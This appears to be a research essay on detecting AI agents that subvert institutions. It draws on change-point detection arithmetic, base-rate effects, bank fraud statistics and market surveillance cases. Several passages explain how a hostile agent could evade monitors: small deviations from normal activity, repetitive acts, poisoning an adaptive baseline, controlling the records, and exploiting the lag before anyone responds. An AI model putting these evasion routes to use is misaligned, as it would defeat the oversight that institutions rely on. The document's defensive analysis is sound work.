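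The figure of 1,380 acts is on the high side, because a threshold of ln(*G*) is enough to keep false alarms at least *G* acts apart on average, but a lower one would often do. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives exact formulas for a standard version of the problem, and with the same *G* and *D* the result is about 820 acts. The slow agent would then trigger the alarm after 82 days and the fast agent after about 20 hours, which is still a hundred times sooner.

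### The acts that follow the alarm

An alarm doesn't stop anything by itself. If the institution needs seven days to investigate and shut the agent down, the agent keeps working for those seven days at whatever speed it has:

total hostile acts = ln(*G*) / *D* + acts per day × response lag in days

| Acts per day | Days until alarm | Acts until alarm | Acts during a 7-day response | Total hostile acts |
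|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138 | 1,380 | 70 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 1,380 | 700 | 2,080 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1,380 | 7,000 | 8,380 |

The detection lag falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, yet the number of hostile acts rises almost sixfold. The fast agent does 84% of its damage after the alarm, compared with 5% for the slow one. To hold the fast agent to the slow one's total of 1,450 acts, the institution would have to respond within about 100 minutes of the alarm. Even if a monitor raised the alarm on the first hostile act, the fast agent would commit 7,000 more before the institution responded.

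The effect on the margin depends on how the subverter becomes entrenched. If entrenchment takes only 5,000 payments, the slow agent's window is 500 days, and the institution stops it with 355 days to spare. The fast agent's window is five days. The alarm comes after 1.4 days, but the seven-day response ends more than three days too late. If the subverter also has to wait 30 days for an appointment, the fast agent's window becomes 35 days and the margin is almost 27 days. An institution can therefore benefit from the early alarm if its procedures for granting power are slow, but it may not if it grants power in proportion to work done.

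Speed makes no difference to detection when a subverter needs only a few acts. An agent that could entrench itself with 200 payments would usually finish before the score reached the threshold, whether it made 10 payments a day or 1,000. Many of the most damaging acts of subversion are single decisions, such as the release of XZ Utils that contained the backdoor. The formula is much more useful for an office that makes thousands of similar decisions, such as approving payments or benefit claims, than for the appointment of a central bank governor.

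### Counting false alarms by the year

Institutions usually think about false alarms per month or year, because each one takes an investigator's time. A limit of one false alarm per million acts stops being adequate when traffic grows. If each of the 10,000 agents in the example goes from 10 payments a day to 1,000, the institution will have ten false alarms a day instead of one every ten days.

To keep the yearly number of false alarms the same, the institution has to raise *G* a hundredfold, to 100 million. This raises the threshold by ln(100), or 4.6, from 13.8 to 18.4. The alarm then comes after about 1,840 hostile acts instead of 1,380. For an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day, the delay grows from 1.4 days to 1.8.

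A hundredfold increase in traffic therefore raises the number of acts needed for detection by only a third. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of *G*, a stricter limit on false alarms adds few acts, at least compared with a loss of evidence per act. But those extra acts take longer to accumulate when the subverter is slow. A subverter who stays at 10 acts a day while every honest agent speeds up will go unnoticed for 184 days instead of 138.

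Itkin met the same issue on a smaller scale when looking for errors in AI-written text. If each document is about 120 tokens (words or word fragments) long, a limit of one false alarm per 100 documents is roughly 120 times stricter than a limit of one per 100 tokens. Two monitors with "a 1% false-alarm rate" may therefore react at very different speeds.

### How far real monitors fall short

The formula describes an ideal monitor, and Itkin measured how far several real ones fall short of it. The monitors had to detect when an AI system writing a text began to hallucinate, that is, to make claims its source material didn't support. The test set had 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination, and each word or word fragment counted as an act.

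With one false alarm allowed per 100 fragments, the formula gave a detection delay of 1.3 fragments. The best monitors took 11 to 13 fragments to detect the hallucinations they caught, but every monitor missed more than two-thirds of them. When Itkin included the missed hallucinations, the delay was 56 to 66 fragments.

Much of the gap arose because the best monitor extracted only about one part in 4.5 of the evidence in its data. The same shortfall in the payment office would delay the alarm from 1,380 acts to about 6,200, which is 20 months' work for the slow agent and six days' for the fast one. An independent researcher's test on hallucinations can't show how large the shortfall would be for subversion, but it suggests that an actual office would struggle to raise the alarm within 1,380 acts.

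### Missing records, repeated acts and familiar behaviour

The formula also requires that the institution record the acts, that each act bring new evidence, and that hostile acts look different from honest ones. An institution may not meet these conditions.

An office's accounting system records every payment, and an AI agent, unlike Montes, works through computers that can record much more. *Beyond Zero*, a proposal from two of Google's security staff for controlling access to company data, says a company could log, among other things, the instructions an agent receives, the plans it draws up and the tools it uses (Valente and Zalewski, 2026). Such records might also raise *D*, because a plan can reveal a purpose that a payment does not.

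If the office recorded only a random half of the hostile agent's payments, the agent would make twice as many, about 2,760, before the alarm went off. If the subverting party controlled the records, the alarm might never go off.

Repetition is a less obvious problem. When the office pays for one purchase in 20 instalments, all 20 payments reflect a single choice of supplier. If that supplier is new, a monitor that treats each payment as a separate choice adds 7.4 to the agent's score, more than half of what it needs for an alarm. Honest agents also pay in instalments, so the office would soon have many false alarms. A monitor that counts each purchase once avoids this, but it needs 1,380 purchases to raise an alarm, or 27,600 payments at 20 per purchase.

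The earlier survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes extensions of the theory to observations that depend on one another. These extensions are hard to apply with confidence. In Itkin's test, the usual correction overstated the effect of dependence about tenfold.

Faster activity is probably more repetitive. A thousand payments an agent makes in one day are likely to have more in common than a thousand spread over 100 days, since they may come from the same instructions and the same pile of invoices. If so, an agent working a hundred times faster gives the monitor less than a hundred times as much evidence per day, and the detection lag falls by less than a factor of a hundred.

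The delay before an alarm depends most on how much hostile acts differ from honest ones. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) points out that the delay is inversely related to the statistical distance between them. If that distance, *D*, falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the alarm takes 13,800 acts, which is nearly four years at 10 acts a day and two weeks at 1,000. Montes kept the distance small by searching only for topics that her job explained.

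Ramtin and colleagues show mathematically that a covert party can do damage faster only by becoming easier to detect. This should reassure a defender who mainly worries about theft of money or data, where the damage grows with the amount taken. It is less reassuring when the damage comes from a few decisions that the rules allow, such as choosing one qualified bidder over another.

To use CUSUM, an institution must also know what hostile acts look like, and few have any examples of AI subversion to learn from. They can instead use anomaly detection, which flags whatever departs from a baseline of normal activity. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts this with signature detection, which looks for known kinds of attack. In tests for the US military's research agency DARPA, signature detectors did much worse against new attacks.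 Anomaly detection can catch these, but it also flags new kinds of honest work.

### When the baseline moves

Most research on change-point detection assumes that the pattern of normal activity is known (Mei, 2006, *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*). In an institution that is adopting AI, that pattern may change every month.

Small changes in honest behavior can cause many false alarms. If the payment office opens a new branch and the share of payments that its honest agents send to new suppliers rises from 10% to 13%, their scores will drift up instead of down. Each honest agent will then set off an alarm every few thousand payments, compared with once in a million or more before. At 1,000 payments a day, each agent will set one off every few days.

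A fixed baseline of normal activity produces false alarms whenever honest work changes. The office could let the monitor update its baseline, but Axelsson warned that an attacker might train a self-learning system to classify illegitimate activity as normal, so the baseline may come to include the subversion.

An account's speed has so far been evidence in itself. If only one honest account in 10,000 ever performs 1,000 acts in a day, and a hostile AI agent always does, then a day of 1,000 acts is 10,000 times as likely from the hostile agent. This adds 9.2 to the score, two-thirds of the threshold, before the monitor has examined any of the acts. A burst of activity can therefore expose a machine in a single day, even if each act looks innocent.

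Legitimate AI agents weaken this evidence. Once one honest account in five performs 1,000 acts a day, the hostile agent is only five times as likely as an honest account to produce the same burst, so the burst adds 1.6 instead of 9.2. A second fast day adds almost nothing, because an honest account that uses an AI agent one day will probably use it again the next.

Valente and Zalewski write that this change is already under way, and that companies can no longer assume that people carry out the actions on their systems or that those actions happen at human speed. In one of their examples, an administrator makes a series of changes in rapid succession. The pace suggests that the administrator is using an AI agent, which may be legitimate. The activity becomes suspicious because the same person has just been looking up basic things that any experienced administrator would know.

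An institution can recover some of the lost evidence by comparing AI agents with other AI agents that do the same work. High speed then no longer makes an agent stand out, so the monitor has to rely on what the agents do. In another of Valente and Zalewski's examples, an agent that normally reads sales reports tries to open a confidential strategy document. The proposed system compares the request with the work of the employee who instructed the agent. A mismatch could be strong evidence at any speed, though the example is hypothetical. The comparison would reveal little about an agent whose ordinary duties already include the decisions that a subverter wants to change.

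### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile, and a test flags 99% of hostile accounts and 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 accounts, it will almost certainly flag the hostile one, but also about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones, so only about one flag in 100 will be correct.

Axelsson applied these numbers to a medical test before turning to computer security. People tend to look at the 99% and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually ill or, in computer security, actually hostile.

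His calculation for a small computer network, which assumed 100,000 events a day and two intrusions among them, was even less encouraging. With one false alarm per 1,000 innocent events, staff would have about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be right. For two-thirds of them to be right, the system would have to catch every intrusion and wrongly flag no more than one innocent event in 100,000. In the test results he compared, several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times as high. Those systems are more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor, including those banks use to look for fraud.

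An alarm doesn't end the detection lag if staff ignore it. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships suggested that most lose faith in a warning system well before half its alarms are false.

More activity can help here because it allows more tests. Before any test, the odds that a given account is hostile are 1 to 9,999, and each independent flag multiplies them by 99. The chance that the account is hostile is about 50% after two flags and about 99% after three. CUSUM uses the same principle, adding up evidence from many acts. A monitor can run a second and third test within minutes if the agent is fast, but may need weeks if it is slow.

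But the flags have to be independent. If a system flags an honest employee's account because she works at night, it will flag the account again tomorrow for the same reason, and the second flag adds very little evidence.

Legitimate AI agents can also lower the base rate of hostile acts. If they multiply honest acts by 100 while the number of hostile acts stays the same, hostile acts become a hundred times rarer for a test that examines acts one at a time. With one hostile act in a million instead of one in 10,000, only about one flag in 10,000 would be right. In 2000, Axelsson similarly predicted that faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. A hostile agent that speeds up as much as the honest ones would cancel the effect. Testing whole accounts avoids much of the problem, since each account counts once however busy it is.

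A monitor flags an agent sooner if the agent acts faster, but an investigator still needs the same amount of time to check the flagged accounts. If one investigator spends half a day on each of the 101 flagged accounts, in no particular order, they will take about 25 working days on average, or five weeks, to reach the hostile one. In that time, an agent that makes 10 payments a day will have made another 350, and one that makes 1,000 a day will have made another 35,000.

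One remedy is to treat the first alarm as a reason to look more closely. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure that collects data at a constant rate until CUSUM raises an alarm, and then as fast as possible until there is enough evidence to clear the process or stop it. An institution could similarly review a flagged agent's recent work in detail before opening a formal inquiry.

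AI may make such reviews much quicker. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, list insider-threat detection among the defences that have required too much human effort and reacted too slowly. They think AI agents could ease both problems because they can read large amounts of material without tiring, but the paper doesn't measure how well an AI investigator would do. If AI cut each check from half a day to five minutes, one reviewer could clear all 101 flags in under nine hours.

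Valente and Zalewski propose an even faster check, in which the system interrupts a suspicious action and asks the user to touch a physical security key. Within seconds, this could expose an outsider who has stolen a password. But an employee using an AI agent to subvert the institution would have the key and pass the check.

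## What does automated fraud detection show about speed and volume?

Banks have used automated monitoring against criminals for decades, so their record is a practical test of whether fast, high-volume activity is easier to catch. The results depend heavily on the type of fraud. British banks stop more than two-thirds of attempted card fraud by value before any money is lost. But fraud by bank employees is still most often discovered through a tip.

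### Payment cards

When somebody pays by card, the shop's bank asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. While the customer waits, the issuing bank's software compares details such as the amount, type of shop, country and device with the card's past use and with known frauds. It then calculates a score that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and the bank approves the payment, declines it or asks for more proof, such as a one-time passcode.

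The bank's decision depends on the amount at stake as well as the score. Suppose that declining an honest payment costs the bank £5 in staff time and lost goodwill, and that the software gives a payment a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If the payment is for £600, approving it costs the bank £12 on average and declining it costs £4.90, so the bank should decline. If the payment is for £50, approving it costs only £1 on average, so the bank should let it through. A thief who keeps each purchase small is therefore more likely to succeed.

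UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, publishes yearly fraud totals in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which counts each defrauded card as one case.

| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value stopped | £986.0m | £1,333.3m |
| Value lost | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Share of attempted value stopped | 61% | 69% |
| Cases with a loss | 1.82m | 3.78m |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |

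In cash terms, criminals attempted about 20% more card fraud in 2025 than in 2016 but stole slightly less, and they had to use twice as many cards to do it. Losses also fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. The banks compile these figures themselves, and the value stopped is harder to verify than the value lost because people don't report fraud that was prevented.

In the earlier payment office example, a fast agent did most of its damage between the alarm and the response. Card issuers have almost no such gap, because the software that detects a suspicious payment can also decline it. Card scoring has limited criminals' speed much more than their scale. A sudden run of purchases on one card raises its fraud score and the software declines the next one, so a thief gains very little by working faster. Thieves can still gain by using more cards, and UK Finance describes a clear move towards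 more cases of lower value.

Automated fraud detection works well because card fraud is unusually easy to learn from. British banks confirm more than 10,000 cases a day, and each one gives the software another labelled example, a payment known to be fraudulent. Most of the labels come from customers who report payments they don't recognise, often within weeks.

The bank can also act on what it learns, because it can decline a payment without consulting a court, a regulator or another company. If it declines an honest payment, the customer can usually pay some other way, and if it approves a fraudulent one, it almost always refunds the customer. Because most mistakes are easy to correct, the bank can decline a payment that has only a 2% chance of being fraudulent, whereas no institution could dismiss an official on a 2% chance that she was working for somebody else.

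### Payments the victim approves

The same banks do much worse when a criminal persuades a customer to send the money. In 2025 British customers lost £576.4 million to this authorised fraud, 19% more than the year before. The average loss was about £2,300, almost 15 times the average for card fraud. The customer makes the payment, often from their usual device and with the correct passcode, so it passes identity checks.

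Banks have made progress against scams that divert a payment meant for someone else. If a criminal poses as a solicitor and sends a house buyer new account details, for example, the bank can compare the name the buyer enters with the name on the account. These scams accounted for over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

A name check can't help a customer who pays the company they meant to pay if that company is selling a fake investment. Losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. UK Finance explains that such scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. In effect, the early payments become part of the bank's baseline for that customer. Some victims take years to realise what has happened, so part of the rise in 2025 comes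 from scams that began earlier.

A subverted official is in a similar position to these customers. She has real authority to award a contract, so a monitor that checks her identity will pass her every time. The institution can still compare her decision with an independent record, as the banks do with names, and might find that the winning company has no staff. But if she has chosen one qualified bidder over another for a hidden reason, there may be no record that contradicts her.

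### Money laundering

In money laundering, the bank's customer is the criminal or works for one, and so has no reason to complain. Governments therefore require banks to look for laundering. Much of the monitoring relies on fixed rules. A rule might flag an account that receives several cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week, or one that receives a large sum and sends it abroad the same day. Each match creates an alert, and an analyst reviews the account and either closes the alert or reports the activity to the authorities.

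Rapid withdrawals also count as evidence of money laundering, since few honest customers empty an account an hour after filling it. But a launderer who knows about a rule that flags them can wait a week or use smaller sums, in which case the rule slows the laundering but doesn't detect it.

American banks and other businesses file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They filed 4.8 million in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN counts reports but not alerts, so its figures can't show what share of alerts leads to a report. Banks are generally thought to close most alerts without filing a report, as the base-rate arithmetic would suggest.

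The share of reports that authorities use is also uncertain. FinCEN's partial figures show that subjects of five FBI programmes, including those on complex financial crime and public corruption, appeared in about 20,100 suspicious activity reports, equal to 0.4% of a year's filings. The true share must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies search the same database.

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, use the filings heavily, but mostly after they already suspect someone. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. The system may therefore not shorten the detection lag much, although it can shorten the response lag once investigators have identified a suspect.

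The FBI's public corruption programme is the closest of the five to institutional subversion. Of its active investigations, 27.4% were linked to suspicious activity reports or reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN doesn't say how many of those investigations began with the reports.

Banks also rarely learn whether their suspicions were correct. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that FinCEN lacked feedback on how law enforcement uses the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. GAO recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies to produce government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations. A bank that blocks a card payment may hear from the customer that day. If it reports a possible launderer, it may never hear anything, so it ends up with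 many flags but very few labels showing which were correct, and adding more flags doesn't fix this.

A fixed threshold can produce more and more reports, as the separate rule on large cash transactions shows. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculated that the higher threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. It also found that law enforcement agencies accessed only a small percentage of the reports.

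But raising the threshold would also lose evidence. According to the IRS, the main subject had a cash report for less than $20,000 in nearly half of the investigations its criminal investigators opened. Useful and useless reports mostly involve similar amounts of money, so a higher threshold would remove both. An investigator has to know something else about the person to tell them apart.

The IRS works with other agencies in 94 federal court districts to pick out suspicious activity reports worth pursuing. If the reports were spread evenly, each district would receive about 980 a week. Flagging a launderer sooner may therefore only add a report to a longer queue.

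FinCEN gets quicker results when a victim complains. Its Rapid Response Program helps people and companies recover money stolen through online fraud. In 2025 victims reported losing more than $362.6 million. The authorities and their foreign partners froze half of it and returned $95.5 million, about a quarter of the amount reported. Because the programme starts with a known theft and a known payment, the work is much easier than finding one launderer among millions of customers.

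### Fraud by employees

Employee fraud is closer to subversion from within, because the offender already belongs to the institution. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about employee fraud every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, all investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The offenders range from junior staff to owners, and their offences include theft, bribery and false accounts.

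The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Organisations caught a third of the frauds within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. Of the known American spies in Herbig's database, 27% spied for five years or more. The two samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if thieves leave more evidence than spies.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Customers and suppliers provided most of the rest. Automated monitoring of transactions or data was the first to detect only 3%, slightly fewer than the 4% discovered by accident.

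Automated monitoring was rarely the first to detect a fraud, even in organisations that used it. Some 49% of the victim organisations had proactive data monitoring or analysis in place when the fraud happened. Even if all the frauds that automated monitoring detected first were in these organisations, they would make up only about 6% of the frauds there. Banks and other financial firms have long used automated monitoring, but they still found 40% of the frauds committed by their own people through tips.

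Monitoring is associated with shorter frauds and smaller losses. In organisations that had it, the median duration was 9 months and the median loss was $70,000, compared with 16 months and $150,000 in those that didn't. Frauds first detected by automated monitoring lasted a median of 7 months.

These figures can't show how much of the difference monitoring caused. Organisations with a code of conduct also had shorter frauds (12 months compared with 18), although a code of conduct can't detect anything by itself. Well-run organisations probably have more of every kind of control and also notice problems sooner. Size may also explain some of the difference, since 17% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had data monitoring, compared with 58% of larger ones.

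The sample has another bias, which may make monitoring look less useful than it is. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had worked on. If a monitor stops a theft in its first week, the loss is usually small, and the investigator will describe a different case. The 3% therefore reflects how large frauds are detected, and we can learn little from it about how many small ones monitoring stops early.

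Many organisations also use fairly simple tools. In ACFE and SAS's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 51% of respondents said their organisations used anomaly detection or similar exception reports, and 25% said they used AI or machine learning. Only 29% automated any routine part of an investigation. These figures are a rough guide, because the survey had 713 usable responses from more than 77,000 invitations and SAS sells anti-fraud software. Better tools might raise the 3%, but one respondent pointed out that fraud often involves information nobody entered into the system, which no analysis of the entries would reveal.

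### Do faster losses lead to earlier discovery?

ACFE also calculated the money lost per month, which it calls the velocity of fraud. If a higher volume of hostile activity made it easier to detect, the schemes with the highest monthly losses should be the shortest.

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
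| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |
| Ordinary employee | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Schemes by three or more people cost almost six times as much per month as schemes by one person, but the median duration was 12 months for both. If organisations had noticed each fraud once it had cost them about $55,000, they would have caught the larger groups after two months instead of 12. Owners and executives took money more than three times as fast as ordinary employees, and their schemes lasted nearly three times as long. At that rate, they would have taken $50,000, the ordinary employee's total, in less than two and a half months.

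The types of fraud don't show a simple relationship between monthly losses and duration either. False financial statements cost $41,700 a month, far more than any other type, and also lasted longest, at 24 months. Fraudulent refunds and other thefts through the cash register cost only $1,200 a month and lasted 12 months. Expense fraud also had low monthly losses, at $1,900, but lasted 18 months.

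The velocities in the table are less informative than they look, because each is the median loss divided by the median duration. When three groups have the same duration, their velocities differ only because their losses do. The table compares groups of cases, so speed and early discovery could still be linked among the individual schemes within each group.

Money lost per month also doesn't show how many hostile acts occur per day. Three people might rig a single large contract, while a cashier steals small sums every shift. The contract costs more but gives a monitor only one decision to examine. So the table is poor evidence about an AI agent that performs thousands of small hostile acts. It is better evidence against the looser claim that an institution will soon notice a subverter because the harm is growing quickly.

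Collusion is one possible explanation for the equal durations. Many organisations require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. An employee who steals alone has to get past the second person, but two who work together can produce paperwork that looks complete. A group may therefore commit more hostile acts per month than one person, while each act provides less evidence. Under the alarm formula, if the acts come six times as fast and each provides one-sixth of the evidence, the alarm comes no sooner. ACFE's data can't show whether this happened.

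The long careers of dishonest executives probably have more to do with power. An executive can override a control, explain away an odd payment or discourage a subordinate from asking about it. When executives were caught, their organisations left them unpunished in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for ordinary employees. Like the Guptas, some executives may have been nearly entrenched before anyone with authority became suspicious.

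The way ACFE chose its cases might make fast schemes look shorter than they are. A slow scheme caught after two months would rarely be an investigator's largest case, so the short schemes in the sample should tend to be fast ones. Even so, schemes in the groups with the fastest losses were caught no earlier. But investigators chose which cases to report, and undiscovered frauds are missing, so these are only associations in a non-random sample.

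Nearly half of the frauds involved two or more people. A subverter with AI agents could work as fast as a large group while relying on fewer accomplices who might talk. Investigators reported at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of cases, most often that the offender was living beyond their means. Colleagues would lose some of these clues if AI agents did the work, although the person directing the agents might still show them.

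### Which kind of fraud does subversion resemble?

Institutional subversion most resembles fraud by employees, and especially fraud by executives. The table compares subversion with all three kinds of fraud on the conditions that help automated detection.

| | Card fraud | Money laundering | Employee fraud | Institutional subversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases to learn from | Millions a year | Few, because feedback is poor | Few in any one organisation | Almost none |
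| Who is likely to complain | The cardholder | Usually nobody | Colleagues, customers and suppliers | Perhaps a colleague or a losing rival |
| Does the offender have authority to act? | No | Yes, over the account | Often | Usually |
| Who can stop it | The card issuer, at once | Banks, police and courts | Managers, unless they are involved | Possibly people the subverter controls |
| Can the institution undo the harm? | Usually, with a refund | Sometimes | Often not: 56% of victims recovered nothing | Often not |

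Money laundering is hard to detect for some of the same reasons, mainly that there are few labelled cases and few complaints. But a launderer is normally a customer with no power over the bank's investigators. A corrupt executive has that power, and a subverter may gain it. An employee's hostile acts are also often part of the job, such as approving an invoice or choosing a supplier, so they look like ordinary work even to a colleague who sees them.

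Subversion is probably harder to detect than employee fraud in one respect, because theft usually leaves a shortfall in the accounts, while an official who steers a policy towards a hidden party's interests may leave none. Accountants who compare the books with the bank balance may find a shortfall without suspecting anyone, and frauds exposed by such reconciliations lasted a median of 8 months.

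How well the comparison with card fraud holds depends on which decisions a subverter wants to change. Suppose an AI agent secretly alters a benefits office's decisions so that hundreds of eligible people a day lose their payments. Many will complain, and the office can check each complaint against its rules, so it will soon have plenty of labelled cases. This subversion would look more like card fraud, and a faster agent would probably be exposed sooner. If the agent instead approves hundreds of payments to ineligible people, few recipients will report it, so the same number of hostile acts may produce no complaints.

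An institution can partly make up for this by sending each losing bidder the grounds for a contract decision, or by having staff outside the office recheck a random sample of approved claims. The bidders have a reason to object, so they would complain as customers do, and the rechecks would supply labels that a monitor could learn from. Neither method would reveal much about a single appointment or policy decision on which reasonable officials might disagree.

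## What does the surveillance of financial markets show?

Market surveillance detects sudden harm within minutes, but some of the best-known frauds and manipulations in finance lasted for years. If records are enough to expose fast activity, misconduct should be caught sooner in financial markets than in almost any other institution, because computer programs have traded there faster than people can follow for about two decades and exchanges record every order.

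Noticing that something is wrong, explaining it and acting on it each take time. An exchange can sometimes act without an explanation, but a regulator usually needs one to charge a trader.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas was a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

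Knight had installed new code on its servers in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which divided a customer's order into smaller ones. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but a change in 2005 disabled the count, and nobody tested the function again. When 212 customer orders set off Power Peg, it kept trading. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

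Knight could have noticed the fault before it did any harm. From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened.

The positions were collecting in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The program went on trading while staff looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

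Knight could have disconnected the program without knowing what had gone wrong, but it had no procedure for when to do so and no automatic stop. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered within roughly the first second.

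As in the payment office example, most of the harm came after somebody had noticed. The case was also unusually easy to notice because nobody was hiding anything and Knight was losing its own money, two conditions a subverter would try to avoid.

Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight more than 14 months after the 45 minutes of trading.

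### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The fall began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together with the SEC. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives this sequence:

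| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, even though there were few real buyers. Anyone monitoring the market who treated heavy trading as a sign of health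 would have been wrong.

The pause came from a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too far. The exchange's software checked for a chain of automatic sales that would push the price beyond a set range. When it detected one, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure eased during those five seconds and buyers came back.

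The software could stop the fall without identifying who or what had caused it, but people needed much longer to find the cause. The regulators' staff published a preliminary report after 12 days, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). The full findings took almost five months.

The existing US rules for pausing the whole stock market were not triggered that day. Regulators soon introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares if their price moved 10% in five minutes, and later replaced it with price bands. Software now calculates a share's average price over the past five minutes and prevents trades too far above or below it. The limit is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate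 rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Pauses can also do harm if they are badly coordinated. At about 2:45 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, many trading firms' own programs stopped as a precaution, and some firms left the market. This removed buyers for individual shares just as the E-mini was recovering. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, but few other institutions could undo so many bad decisions that quickly.

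### Five years to charge Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel.

According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at once and kept them at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to buy. Those traders, or their programs, might take the orders as a sign that the price was about to fall, and their selling pushed it down. Sarao profited from the price swings as he switched the program on and off.

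According to the CFTC, he used the program on more than 400 days between April 2010 and April 2015, and his total trading profit was about $40 million. On 12 days that it examined closely, his orders at times made up 40% of all sell orders in the market, and he cancelled over 99% of the program's orders without a trade. On 4 May 2010, two days before the crash, he had the fifth-highest trading volume in the contract.

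Even this much activity did not expose him within days, partly because honest high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders, so a cancellation is weak evidence of spoofing. The offence depends on what the trader intended when he placed the order. Other traders couldn't easily complain about him because they saw only the total number of contracts on offer at each price, not who was offering them. The American law that expressly bans spoofing took effect only in July 2011.

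Better evidence of Sarao's intentions came from a 2009 email in which he asked a brokerage for help programming a "cancel if close" function, which would cancel an order when the market came near it. The law firm Hagens Berman says that its client, a whistleblower, prompted the case. The firm has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, investigators relied on a tip even in one of the best-recorded markets in the world, as employers often do when they uncover fraud.

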